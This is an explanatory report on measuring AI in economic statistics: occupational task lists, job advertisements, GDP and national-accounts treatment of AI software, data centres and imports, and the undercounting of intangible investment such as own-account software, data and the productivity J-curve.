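Most of the 79 missing tasks seem to reflect incomplete O\*NET descriptions rather than AI adoption, although the six occupations studied are too few to be sure about other occupations. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) mentions only five tasks that a related research post attributed to AI adoption, including prompt design in software engineering and reviewing AI-generated legal material. The interviews also matched only 75% of the 118 tasks that O\*NET listed. Some of the unmatched tasks may be obsolete, and workers may have forgotten to mention others.

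The finding also supports treating prompt writing as a task within existing jobs. Researchers can add it to a task list without creating a new occupation or waiting for the next SOC edition. But a task list doesn't show how much time each task takes. Reporters in the newsroom could shift most of their time from writing articles to checking them, and both tasks could still be on their list.

The tasks O\*NET lists for AI developers may be too broad as well as too old. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, found them too coarse to track the automation of AI research, even in the occupations closest to "AI researcher". *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a separate way to track it. The Labor Department has also asked for ideas on improving O\*NET, partly to make its data more timely and detailed (PolicyRisk, *Labor Department Seeks Career Tool Feedback*).

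### Job advertisements and online profiles

Job advertisements show new kinds of work much sooner than official surveys do, because employers write them continuously and use new titles as soon as they appear. They also often list the skills employers want. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has used them to measure how much different industries rely on AI skills. Its researchers classify vacancies by searching the advertisements for keywords associated with AI. This method can find a machine-learning vacancy at a bank even if the job's official occupation code would be software developer.

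The results depend heavily on the keywords. A narrow list of technical terms will miss new ones, but adding terms each year can make AI hiring appear to grow when only the list has grown. A broad term such as "AI" will also match job ads for salespeople who have to use a chatbot, and every ad from a company that calls itself "AI-powered". To count builders, researchers have to separate skills for making AI from skills for using it.

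Advertisements also describe what employers ask for, which may differ from the work. Coyle and Poquiz mention employers asking for several programming languages when the job mainly involves spreadsheets. The interview project offers some evidence of the same mismatch. Although it gives a better account of what workers do, its list matched 72.5% of the activities in job advertisements, barely more than O\*NET's 70.2%, as EconoTimes reports.

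Vacancies are also hard to compare with official occupation figures, because they measure attempts to hire rather than people in jobs. One advertisement can represent ten positions or a position that nobody fills. A bank that retrains its own analysts to build AI may not advertise at all. Some occupations and employers advertise less online, so even a large collection of advertisements can be unrepresentative. Access is also an obstacle, because private companies hold much of the data and don't fully disclose their methods. Meisenbacher and colleagues built open-source tools to extract tasks, skills and occupation codes from more than 155 million advertisements, and other researchers can use these tools to check results.

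Professional profiles on sites such as LinkedIn come closer to a count of people in jobs, and they can show a researcher moving from a university to a company. But people write their own profiles, choose flattering titles and may not update them for years. People who work in technology or are looking for a job are probably also more likely to have a profile. In *New Approaches to Characterize Industries* (Orrell 2025), a collection of papers from a workshop on measuring AI, Prasanna Tambe points to the lack of reliable, current data on individual AI professionals. Julia Lane adds that counting new PhDs in AI isn't a good substitute, because it is unclear how much many of them contribute to the field. She suggests following experts who attend AI conferences, which would identify leading researchers but miss most of the engineers who apply their work.

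Advertisements and profiles are most useful alongside official figures. Researchers could take the official number of data scientists and use profiles to estimate what share of them build AI models. Advertisements would suit this estimate less well, because new vacancies may ask for AI skills that most existing data scientists don't have. They are better for spotting new titles and changes in demand, which the committee could use as evidence when it considers a new occupation.

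## How is AI recorded in GDP and the national accounts?

Economists use the national accounts to measure how much AI adds to a country's output, which counts of AI firms and workers don't show. The accounts are linked tables from which statisticians calculate gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a quarter or a year. The American accounts, compiled by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), include a great deal of AI-related production under headings such as software, research, computers and construction. But they have no line item for AI itself, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*.

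### Three ways to reach the same total

If statisticians simply added up every sale, they would count flour once when the miller sold it and again in the price of the bread. They therefore add up each producer's value added:

value added = gross output − intermediate inputs

Gross output is roughly what the producer sells, and intermediate inputs are what it uses up, such as the bank's chatbot subscription. The sum across all producers is GDP. A second method adds up what final users spend:

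GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports because the other items include goods made abroad. The third method adds up the income from production: employees' pay, taxes on production and imports minus subsidies, and gross operating surplus, which is what businesses have left before they allow for wear on their equipment. In principle, all three methods give the same answer.

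In the second method, a company's purchase counts directly only if it is fixed investment, meaning spending on an asset that the company will use for more than a year. Software and research qualify. An intermediate input reaches GDP only through the price of whatever it helps to produce. Whether an AI purchase counts directly therefore depends on whether it is classified as fixed investment or as an intermediate input.

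### AI software in three transactions

BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) work through simplified examples in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*. In the first, a telecommunications company pays a software designer $100 for a customer-service program that uses AI. The designer buys $20 of electricity, rent and other inputs, so its value added is $80, its suppliers' is $20, and GDP rises by $100. The spending method also gives $100, recorded as investment in software, and so does the income method, as $60 of pay plus $40 of surplus. A payroll program at the same price would produce the same entries, because the accounts don't separate AI from other software.

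In the second example, the telecommunications company builds the program itself with the staff and equipment it already has. This is own-account production, and statisticians have to estimate its value because nobody buys the result. They record $50 of investment in research for developing the AI and $50 of investment in software for building the program around it. GDP again rises by $100, all of it as gross operating surplus in telecommunications. The company already counts its developers' wages as a cost, so treating their work as a new asset raises the surplus. Software investment therefore includes only half of the $100, and none of it appears in the software industry's figures.

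In the third example, a software designer pays $25 to use an AI coding tool for three months and writes a program that sells for $100. The $25 is an intermediate input. The tool's supplier has value added of $25 and the designer has $75, so GDP rises by $100. The only final spending is the $100 for custom software, which may not contain any AI.

| | AI program sold | AI program built in-house | AI tool used to write a program |
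|---|---|---|---|
| Addition to GDP | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Final spending | $100 of software | $50 of research, $50 of software | $100 of software |
| Value added | Designer $80, its suppliers $20 | Telecommunications company $100 | Designer $75, AI supplier $25 |
| Why the AI is hard to find | Same category as all other software | Split between two categories, in a non-technology industry | Part of the cost of another product |

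Highfill and colleagues warn that treating the $25 in the last case as AI's contribution would leave out any productivity gain from the tool. Such a gain should appear in the designer's surplus, where statisticians can't distinguish it from the effects of good management or a client who pays well.

The answer also depends on the contract. Under the international rules, a software licence is an asset if the buyer expects to use it for more than a year and takes on the risks and rewards of ownership. Regular payments without a long-term contract count as payments for a service. The designer could have written the same program with the same tool, but GDP would have risen by $125 if the $25 had bought a qualifying multi-year licence, because the licence would have counted as investment. GDP would have risen by only $75 if the designer had bought the three-month licence from a foreign supplier.

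The effect on GDP also depends on who the buyer is. A $20 subscription adds $20 to GDP when a household buys it from a domestic company. When a business buys it, the supplier's value added rises by $20 and the buyer's falls by $20, so GDP doesn't change unless the buyer produces more or saves on other purchases.

### A line for AI in the international standard

Countries compile their national accounts using a shared manual, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The 2008 edition doesn't mention AI. The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new edition in March 2025. The recommendation on AI comes from the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*. It keeps AI within computer software but gives it an "of which" line, so that a country can publish its total software investment and show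 how much of it went into AI. The line covers programs "capable of recognition, reasoning, communication, and prediction" in ways that emulate people.

The $100 program in the first transaction would appear on the new AI line. So would the $50 of software in the second, but the $50 of research would stay under research. In the third, nothing would appear on the line if the finished program contained no AI, even though AI had helped to write it. The line will therefore measure investment in AI software, which is only a part of AI production and a poor guide to AI use. It also leaves out AI built into machines, such as a self-driving tractor, which the accounts record as a tractor.

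The new edition also treats data as a produced asset, which statisticians value mainly at its production cost. The 2008 edition counted databases but largely excluded the value of the information in them. Statisticians record training data for a company's own AI under data instead of AI, because counting it under both would inflate investment. Suppose a carmaker spends $40 million on labelled images of roads and $60 million on the driving software that learns from them. Statisticians would record $60 million under AI. If a software company developed the same system for sale and set a price that covered both costs, they could record $100 million under AI. The working group acknowledges this inconsistency. Regular payments for data that an AI system uses while running, such as weather feeds, are intermediate inputs.

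The UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* estimates data investment at £287–303 billion that year, or 11–12% of the value added in the British economy. Only some of this investment relates to AI, and the national accounts may already include part of it as databases, software or research.

The American economists take a different position. Highfill and colleagues write that they "do not view AI itself as an asset type". They argue that AI leads to investment in other things, such as research on algorithms, software that contains AI, and machinery for making advanced chips, all of which the accounts already include. The new SNA also classes AI as software, so a separate line for AI would not raise GDP, but it would give the public a figure for AI investment, which the current American categories do not. Their paper appeared two months before the SNA was adopted, so it doesn't settle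 what BEA will eventually publish.

The international target for countries to adopt the new edition is 2029–2030. Britain was still using the 2008 edition in September 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS) paper *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. To fill in the AI line, agencies will also have to ask businesses how much of their software spending goes on AI. The working group thinks businesses could identify AI spending by looking at what each program can do, but that will be difficult for a company whose office software has gained an AI assistant that isn't priced separately.

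The working group was less convinced that AI needed its own industry code. It saw AI as a new product line, often developed in-house or by existing software companies, and gave higher priority to updating the product classification.

### Building a satellite account

A country can estimate AI production without waiting for the new SNA by building a satellite account, which supplements the national accounts. BEA has built satellite accounts for the marine economy, which it estimated at 1.8% of GDP in 2022, and for the digital economy, at 10.0%. These percentages can't be added because the same product can belong to several accounts. Software, for example, would count towards both the digital economy account and an AI account.

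The work starts from the supply and use tables, which list what each industry produces and who buys it. Highfill and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Choose the product categories that belong to AI production.
2. Estimate what share of each category is AI.
3. Use the tables to work out which industries produced that share, and with how much value added, employment and pay.

Suppose the tables show $200 billion of semiconductor output and statisticians estimate that 40% of it, or $80 billion, is AI chips. If value added is 60% of output for semiconductors in general, they might put AI's contribution to GDP at $48 billion. This assumes that AI chips need the same mix of inputs as other chips, which may be wrong.

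The first step requires a definition of AI. Under the most common definitions, chips, software, computing services and research would count, but statisticians could reasonably disagree about whether to include the construction of data centres. The second step is harder because the tables have no category solely for AI and vary greatly in detail. For example, they have separate categories for three kinds of circular saw blade but only one for all engineering services.

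Outside data can help estimate the AI shares, but each source has a serious gap. American trade statistics list dozens of kinds of semiconductor but group AI chips with others. Nvidia's financial reports give its revenue but may not separate American from foreign production. Private market research is more specific, but it is expensive and less representative than government surveys. Employment figures for data scientists and database architects could give only a rough upper limit on AI software production.

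Government surveys have asked about AI production, but not consistently. A survey of business research for 2019 found 2,590 American companies that spent money on AI research. The 2019 Annual Business Survey found that about 0.5% of private firms sold AI technology in 2016–2018. Both surveys predate ChatGPT and are of little use for measuring AI production now. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) argue in *Measuring AI’s direct contribution to US GDP* that adding suitable questions to government surveys would take many years to produce usable figures. Satellite accounts also need money and staff.

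BEA nevertheless decided to use the data it could get. In June 2026, its director promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year (Arora, 2026). His description of AI production includes data-centre construction and energy use, so it is broader than the four areas his colleagues had focused on.

In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) treat AI as if it were a single sector and estimate its GDP at about $250 billion in 2025, a little under 1% of American GDP. They call the estimate preliminary and urge agencies to start building satellite accounts. A Federal Reserve paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, finds that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's gross output. Their share of its value added could be quite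 different, because they spend heavily on computing, and rented computing can be an intermediate input.

In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) has chosen the product categories for an AI account but still has to work out where AI production takes place and who owns the assets. Its related figures for digital infrastructure leave out spending by property companies that own data centres, because their industry code puts them under real estate, according to The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025*.

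### Data centres and imported chips

Most of the public argument about AI and GDP has concerned data centres, which are very expensive and contain many imported parts. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), estimates that installing one rack of 72 Nvidia AI processors costs $4.5 million. The rack itself accounts for about $3 million, and the rest goes on land, the building, electrical systems, cooling and other items.

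Suppose the rack comes from abroad and everything else is American. GDP excludes the $0.12 million spent on land, because buying land produces nothing. Investment rises by about $4.4 million, imports rise by $3 million, and GDP rises by the difference, about $1.4 million. Looking only at investment would overstate the contribution to GDP by a factor of about three.

Subtracting the $3 million of imports only removes foreign production that the investment figure had included, so it is misleading to call it a "drag" on growth, as commentators often do. If the data-centre owner had cancelled the order, investment and imports would both have been $3 million lower, and the two changes would have offset each other in GDP.

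The same effect is visible in the national figures. American investment in computers and related equipment grew at annualised rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. But imports surged too. Over those nine months, the value of imported servers was almost double what it had been a year earlier, with much of the supply coming from Mexico and Vietnam. Carpinelli and colleagues subtract technology imports from technology investment and compare the result with household spending:

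| 2025 | GDP growth, annualised | Technology investment minus imports | Household consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | −0.6% | Almost 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Second quarter | 3.8% | 0.6 points | 1.7 points |
| Third quarter | 4.3% | 0.2 points | 2.4 points |

Before the subtraction, technology investment appeared to add more than a percentage point to growth in the first quarter. The net contribution averaged around 20% of growth over the nine months. This is substantial for spending that makes up about 4% of GDP, but consumers contributed more in every quarter.

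Even the net figures can be too low. An American company may design a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and a Mexican plant installs in a server. The server's import price then includes payment for the American design work. The accounts should offset this by recording an export of services, but they may miss part of that export if the income doesn't pass through the right transactions. Statisticians may also mistake some servers for intermediate inputs and leave them out of investment.

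Company reports are even less suitable for measuring AI's contribution. A technology company's capital spending can include land, foreign data centres and equipment unrelated to AI. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the value of Amazon's property and equipment before depreciation (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*). But companies also increasingly lease data centres, and their own capital spending then leaves out part of the construction.

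### What data centres sell

Once a data centre is running, the computing it sells can contribute to GDP as well. Carpinelli and colleagues divide these sales by buyer. A household's ChatGPT subscription is consumption, a defence department's rented computing is government spending, and a foreign company's use of an American data centre is an export. If an AI developer rents computing to train a new model and records the cost as research, that cost counts as investment. All of these enter GDP directly, but a car factory's use of AI does not, because it is an intermediate input.

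In October 2025, cloud companies quoted prices equivalent to $6.6–10.1 million a year for a rack that cost $4.5 million to install and about $0.2 million a year to run. Carpinelli and colleagues conclude that such an investment could pay for itself in roughly a year and that AI services might soon add as much to GDP as the original investment.

That conclusion requires computing capacity to be almost fully used at close to advertised prices, and large customers often negotiate discounts. It also assumes that most of the computing goes to final users. Carpinelli and colleagues know of no data on the split and base this assumption on the early stage of AI adoption in other industries. Knightley (2026), an economist at the bank ING, considers direct consumer spending on AI subscriptions limited, which would leave much depending on exports and model training. If most customers were banks and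 factories, the same rental income would add less to GDP unless AI helped them produce more.

GDP also overstates the contribution of equipment that wears out quickly, because it is a gross measure and doesn't deduct the value that processors lose as they age. A company that replaces its processors every few years adds to investment each time. The effect on net income, which deducts this loss, is likely to be much smaller over a long period.

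Measuring value added by industry captures these sales as well as investment. By this measure, Carpinelli and colleagues find that technology industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to annualised growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, more than net investment did. But more than half of the second-quarter figure came from computer systems design and related services, which employs many programmers who may not have worked on AI. The higher estimate therefore includes more of AI's output than the net investment figure, but also more activity unrelated to AI.

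### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of AI's contribution to US economic growth in 2025 vary widely. Gizmodo reports that the Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of growth in the first half of the year to information-processing equipment and software. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39% of growth in the third quarter to AI-related investment, while Goldman Sachs's chief economist described AI's contribution over the year as "basically zero".

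The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and categories, but whether imports are subtracted makes an especially large difference. For the first half of 2025, the research firm Evercore ISI calculated a share of 70% before subtracting imports. After subtracting them, its result was close to the Bank of Italy economists' much lower figure. Furman's figure is also a share of investment spending before subtracting imports.

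Soto and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve Board, try to make the subtraction more precise. They add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade in computers and parts. Some imported computers go to households, however, and subtracting those from business investment would remove too much. To reduce this error, they scale down computer imports by a weight:

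weight = imports of capital goods ÷ (imports of capital goods + imports of consumer goods)

They treat exports in the same way. If the country imported $90 billion of capital goods and $60 billion of consumer goods, the weight would be 0.6. The weight reflects trade in general, so it will be too low if businesses buy an unusually large share of imported computers, as they probably do when filling data centres with servers.

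For the first quarter of 2026, this method gives a net contribution of 0.73 percentage points to annualised growth of 2.1%, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). That is roughly a third of growth, after trade in computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points. Counting investment alone would have given about 1.2 points, or more than half. Knightley also estimates a third for 2026 as a whole.

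The third quarter looks different. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that GDP grew at an annualised 4.3%. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that imports of computers and semiconductors roughly offset the contribution of investment in computers and software to growth. His comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic work. It also subtracts all imported semiconductors, including those used in cars and other products. AI's contribution to growth was therefore probably above zero.

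All these estimates must also separate AI from ordinary computing. Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer investment as a share of GDP and attributes everything above it to AI. This method is sensible for a sudden boom, but Soto and colleagues caution that such baselines become less reliable with time. By 2026, some of the spending above the old trend could reflect new office computers or higher prices.

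Even if the national accounts separated AI activity perfectly, they would not show how much lower GDP would have been without AI. Electricians who wire a data centre might otherwise have wired a hospital, and their work would have counted towards GDP anyway. An AI account could also understate the effect, because workers who would otherwise have been unemployed spend their wages elsewhere and raise output in industries the account excludes.

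## What do statistics on software, data and other intangibles miss?

Software, data, training and reorganised work are intangible capital, meaning lasting productive assets without physical form. The national accounts count some of these assets as investment, using rough rules to value them, and leave out the rest. Much business spending on AI goes into these assets, so errors in measuring them can hide AI's effect on productivity or put it in the wrong year, a problem similar to the one economists had with computers.

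### The computer precedent

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had been buying computers for decades while productivity grew slowly. According to Highfill and Samuels, economists took about 13 years after this remark to agree that information technology had contributed a great deal. They concluded that total factor productivity (TFP) rose between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s mainly because of the industries that made the technology, and that producing it and investing in it together accounted for more than a quarter of economic growth. They found little evidence of wider spillovers to the firms that used it.

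The statistics were part of what changed. In 1999 BEA began to count software as fixed investment, whether a firm bought it or wrote it in-house. A bank's software purchases had been treated as intermediate inputs, but now counted directly in GDP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also made more use of quality-adjusted computer prices.

But better statistics were only part of the explanation. Businesses also started producing and using information technology much faster in the 1990s, and economists needed several years of data to be sure. The precedent is therefore consistent with both the view that the statistics are missing a large effect of AI and the view that most of the effect is still to come.

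### Software that firms write for themselves

A program that a bank writes for its own use has no market price, so BEA values it at what it cost to produce. That is reasonable as long as a cheaper program is usually a smaller or simpler one. AI coding tools weaken the connection. Suppose a bank spent $100 on a program last year and this year uses AI to write an equally good one for $60. Investment in current money falls by $40. To find out what happened to the quantity of software, statisticians divide by a deflator, a price index, and the answer depends on which one they choose:

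| Deflator | Index after AI (before = 100) | Measured real investment |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' wages, unchanged | 100 | $60 |
| Three quarters input costs, one quarter packaged-software prices | 90 | $67 |
| Price of a program of constant quality | 60 | $100 |

Real investment appears to fall by 40% under the wage-based deflator, although the bank has an equally good program. The quality-adjusted deflator correctly shows no change.

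In the United States, own-account software shares a deflator with custom software, according to BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019). This deflator averages a quality-adjusted price for packaged software with an index of input costs, mainly the wages of programmers and systems analysts. The middle row of the table shows such an average, using illustrative weights and assuming that packaged-software prices fall by 40%. If those prices hadn't fallen, the result would have been $60. The American method therefore tends to understate real investment when AI makes in-house programming cheaper.

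The economist Dale Jorgenson objected in 2001 that measured software prices were based partly on programmers' wages, so they rose with pay even if each programmer got more done. Fleming (2023), in *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology*, says the official index includes a productivity adjustment. That would reduce the error if the adjustment kept up with AI's effect on programmers' productivity.

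BEA estimates this cost from wages rather than asking firms what each program cost. It multiplies the number of programmers and analysts by their wages, assumes that they spend about half their time on new or improved software for their employer, and adds benefits and other costs. If AI lets the bank's programmers write twice as many programs, the estimate in current dollars won't change unless their number or pay does. If a loan officer builds a useful tool with an AI assistant, the estimate won't include it, because loan officers aren't programmers.

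A further error can arise when firms spend less on staff and more on AI. BEA estimates the cost of purchased inputs from their usual ratio to pay, and it takes that ratio mainly from the Economic Census, which is held every five years. Suppose the $100 program required $70 of pay and $30 of purchased inputs, while the $60 program required $28 of pay and $32 of inputs, mostly AI services. Applying the old ratio to $28 of pay would give $12 of inputs and a total of $40, which is $20 too low even before a deflator is applied.

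The official price of own-account software fell by only about half a percent a year between 1985 and 2023, a period that included the arrival of the web, open-source code and cloud computing. FRED's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, a series on the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data site, was 109.5 in 1985 and 89.8 in 2023, on a scale where 2017 is 100.

Fleming estimates that the price of software that businesses make for their own use fell by 7.6% a year between 2015 and 2020, 6.5 percentage points a year faster than the official figures showed. He took the growth in the prices of what a company's software department uses, such as developers' time and cloud computing, and subtracted the department's productivity growth. Nobody can observe that productivity directly, because in-house departments don't sell what they make, so he assumed that it grows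 as fast as it does at software companies. If a typical bank's programmers adopt new methods more slowly, he overestimates how fast the price fell. His correction adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to GDP growth.

Errors in estimates of own-account software, which firms write for themselves, have a limited effect partly because the category is fairly small. Businesses invested $693.0 billion in software in 2024, according to BEA's *Updated Summary of NIPA Methodologies* (2025), and FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* puts the own-account part at $97.4 billion, or 14%. BEA still estimates that part from production costs and occupational employment. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced a new deflator for software that consumers buy but listed no change for own-account software.

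### AI that comes bundled, free or constantly improved

Purchased software has a price, but statistics can miss changes in the product. Suppose an office software subscription rises from $30 to $36 a month when the publisher adds an AI assistant. If statisticians treat it as the same product, they will record 20% inflation and no increase in quantity. But if customers value the assistant at $10, they are getting $40 worth of software for $36, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 10%. If few customers wanted the assistant and statisticians count it as an improvement anyway, they will understate inflation.

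The effect of the error depends on who buys the subscription. If a household buys it, overstated inflation makes measured real GDP too low. If a bank buys it as an intermediate input, both the publisher's measured real output and the bank's measured real inputs are too low. The publisher then appears less productive than it is and the bank more productive, while total GDP is about right. Coyle and Poquiz add that even a perfect quality adjustment would not show how much AI each industry was using.

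AI sold separately is hard to price too, because developers often improve a model without changing what they charge. If a subscription costs $20 two years in a row but the model solves problems in the second year that it got wrong in the first, a simple price index shows no change, which leads statisticians to understate real output. They can adjust for quality with hedonic methods, which estimate how much buyers pay for each feature, such as a computer's memory. These methods work best when features are easy to observe and fairly stable. It is much harder to list the features of a general-purpose assistant and put a price on better judgement.

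A badly chosen unit could instead overstate output. Suppose a developer halves its price per word processed, but its new model processes four times as many words to answer a question. The cost of an answer doubles, but an index based on words shows a 50% price cut and four times the output. Those figures would be right only if the new answers were four times as valuable. Highfill and colleagues point to another possible source of overstatement. Demand for AI is estimated to have pushed up the prices of chips and servers, and if a price index missed that increase, it would be recorded as extra quantity. They expect to need private data on AI prices until government agencies collect their own.

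Free AI services have no price to adjust. When a household uses a free chatbot to plan a holiday, the national accounts record no consumption, although the developer pays for the computing. Coyle and Poquiz describe several ways to estimate the missing value. Statisticians could use the cost of providing the service, the price of the paid version, or experiments that measure how much money people would accept to give the service up.

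The estimate depends heavily on whether use is valued at the price of a paid plan or at the cost of providing it. In 2025 roughly 384 million of OpenAI's weekly users were not paying for its standard plan. Valuing their use at $20 a month each gives roughly $92 billion a year worldwide. If serving each of them cost $1 a month, the cost method would give less than $5 billion. The first figure is almost certainly too high, since most of these people had the chance to pay $20 and chose not to.

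When a business uses a free AI assistant, GDP can still include the benefit. If free assistants help a bank's loan officers handle more loans, the extra lending counts as output, but statisticians record no AI input. The bank then appears to have become more productive by itself, while the AI developer has costs and no matching revenue.

### Data valued by the hours spent on it

BEA is preparing to follow the new SNA and count the data that organisations compile for their own use as an asset, valued at cost. Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, sets out the method and estimates that investment in such data grew from $205 billion in 1997 to $875 billion in 2024.

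BEA's calculation starts with an "involvement rate" for each occupation, its estimate of the share of working time that goes into producing lasting data. The rate is 90% for data entry keyers, 60% for database administrators and architects, 40% for data scientists and 10% for software developers. BEA multiplies each rate by the occupation's labour costs, then scales up the result to include equipment and other inputs.

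AI could make such an estimate move in the wrong direction. If a bank replaces ten data entry keyers with software that reads forms, nearly all of their contribution to measured data investment disappears, even if the bank collects more data than before. The proposed deflator adjusts for productivity, but it uses a five-year average for data processing and computer services, so a sudden saving from AI would take years to be fully reflected. If poorly measured software prices already make those industries look less productive than they are, the adjustment will also be too small.

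An asset's cost can also be far from its value. A bank's old records of loan repayments may cost almost nothing to keep but become valuable once a model can learn from them. Coyle and Poquiz note a circularity, since better models raise the value of the data that went into them. Conversely, if a bank pays for an elaborate customer database that nobody uses, the cost method will overstate its value.

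The estimates also depend on method. Santiago Calderón and Rassier (2022) estimated business investment in such data at $186 billion in 2021. The newer figure is more than four times as large. It includes government and covers a later year, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Adding a missing asset to the accounts can lower measured productivity growth. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.* (Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner, 2026) recalculates American growth from 2002 to 2024 with own-account data included. This raised GDP growth by 0.071 percentage points a year but lowered TFP growth by 0.024 points. New data count as output, which raises measured productivity, but the existing stock of data counts as an input, which lowers it. In these estimates, capital's contribution to growth rose by 0.112 points, more than GDP growth did.

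### Training, reorganisation and the productivity J-curve

National accounts leave out some investments altogether. Suppose a bank buys $2 million of AI software and spends $8 million of staff time on learning to use it and redesigning how loans are approved. The accounts record the $2 million as investment but treat the $8 million as an ordinary running cost, although the new procedures may be useful for ten years. In the first year, the bank seems to use many more working hours to produce the same number of loans. Later it produces more loans with the help of an asset that statisticians never recorded.

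Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) worked out the consequences in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Their result follows from two versions of the same growth calculation. Official statistics leave out both the hidden investment and the hidden capital it creates:

growth of measured output = official TFP growth + contribution of measured inputs

The full version includes both:

growth of measured output + *a* × growth of hidden investment = true TFP growth + contribution of measured inputs + *b* × growth of hidden capital

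Here *a* is the value of hidden investment as a share of measured output, and *b* is the income that hidden capital earns as a share of measured output. For simplicity, true TFP growth is also a percentage of measured output. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the error:

true TFP growth − official TFP growth = *a* × growth of hidden investment − *b* × growth of hidden capital

Official statistics understate productivity growth early in the life of a new technology, when firms are rapidly increasing their spending on training and reorganisation but have built up little capital from it. Later, the spending levels off while the capital keeps growing, and the statistics overstate productivity growth.

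In a hypothetical economy, measured output is about $1,000 billion and true TFP grows 1.5% a year. Hidden investment has long been $10 billion a year, but it rises to $20 billion and then to $30 billion, where it stays. Hidden capital starts at $50 billion, loses a fifth of its value each year, and provides annual services worth 30% of the stock at the start of the year.

| Year | Hidden investment | Services of hidden capital | Official TFP growth |
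|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $15 billion | 1.5% |
| 1 | $20 billion | $15 billion | 0.5% |
| 2 | $30 billion | $18 billion | 0.8% |
| 3 | $30 billion | $23.4 billion | 2.0% |
| 4 | $30 billion | $27.7 billion | 1.9% |
| 5 | $30 billion | $31.2 billion | 1.8% |

In year 1, hidden investment rises by $10 billion, or 1% of measured output, and the services of hidden capital don't change, so official growth is one percentage point too low. In year 3, investment is flat and the services rise by $5.4 billion, so official growth is about half a percentage point too high. True productivity growth doesn't change in any of these years. The name "J-curve" comes from the shape of the cumulative error, which dips before it climbs above its starting point.

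To apply this to the United States, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used stock-market values to estimate unrecorded investment. If investors value companies at much more than their recorded assets, and the gap is larger for companies with more computers and software, it may reflect the training and reorganisation that accompanied the technology. After correcting for such investment, they found that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level. But a high market value can also reflect monopoly power or investors' optimism, and either would make hidden capital look larger than it is.

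### A test on American manufacturers

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) looked for the J-curve inside factories. They worked with the Census Bureau to collect data on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses for 2017 and 2021, then compared the performance of businesses that adopted AI for industrial uses with that of businesses that didn't.

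In the simplest comparison, AI adoption was associated with a productivity loss of 1.33 percentage points. But firms that expect to gain most from AI are probably more likely to adopt it, so this comparison could understate the loss for other firms. After correcting for that selection, McElheran and colleagues estimated a short-run loss of around 60 percentage points. Because the correction changes the estimate so much, the results are better evidence that there was a loss than of its size.

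Older businesses lost the most. The factories that adopted AI also held more unfinished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff, which is consistent with a costly rearrangement of production. Businesses that adopted AI before 2017 grew faster over time than others, as expected from the later part of the curve. However, that comparison covers only surviving businesses, so it leaves out any that failed because of their investment.

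The findings match the shape of the J-curve better than its explanation. In the theory of Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, productivity only appears to fall at first, because statisticians overlook the asset that firms are building. But some of the factories' losses seem to have been real. At older factories, about a third of the loss came from giving up established management practices, such as tracking production targets, which is closer to destroying intangible capital than to creating it. The data also end before ChatGPT and include the pandemic. A system that inspects parts on an assembly line may also need a very different reorganisation from an assistant that drafts letters.

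### When better services reduce recorded output

Even perfect investment records would miss improvements that remove the need for a purchase. Coyle and Poquiz use Hulten and Nakamura's (2017) term "output-saving" technical change for cases in which people are better off while recorded output falls.

Suppose a family would have paid a lawyer $300 to draw up a simple will and instead gets an equally good one from a free AI assistant. The family has the will and keeps its $300, but GDP is $300 lower. If the family spends the money on a weekend away, GDP returns to its old level, even though the family now has both the will and the holiday. Coyle and Poquiz give the similar example of a chatbot that accurately tells patients whether they need to see a doctor. Fewer appointments could reduce recorded health care without making patients less healthy.

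The accounts capture the $300 saving better when a business makes it. The law firm's value added falls by $300, but the business spends $300 less, so its value added rises by the same amount. An airline that uses AI to save fuel likewise adds more value per flight. Output-saving change is therefore mainly a problem for services that households would otherwise buy.

Governments often value the output of public services by what they cost to provide. If AI lets a welfare office process the same claims with fewer staff, its recorded output can fall along with its payroll. Coyle and Poquiz would measure results instead, such as how quickly and accurately claimants get their money.

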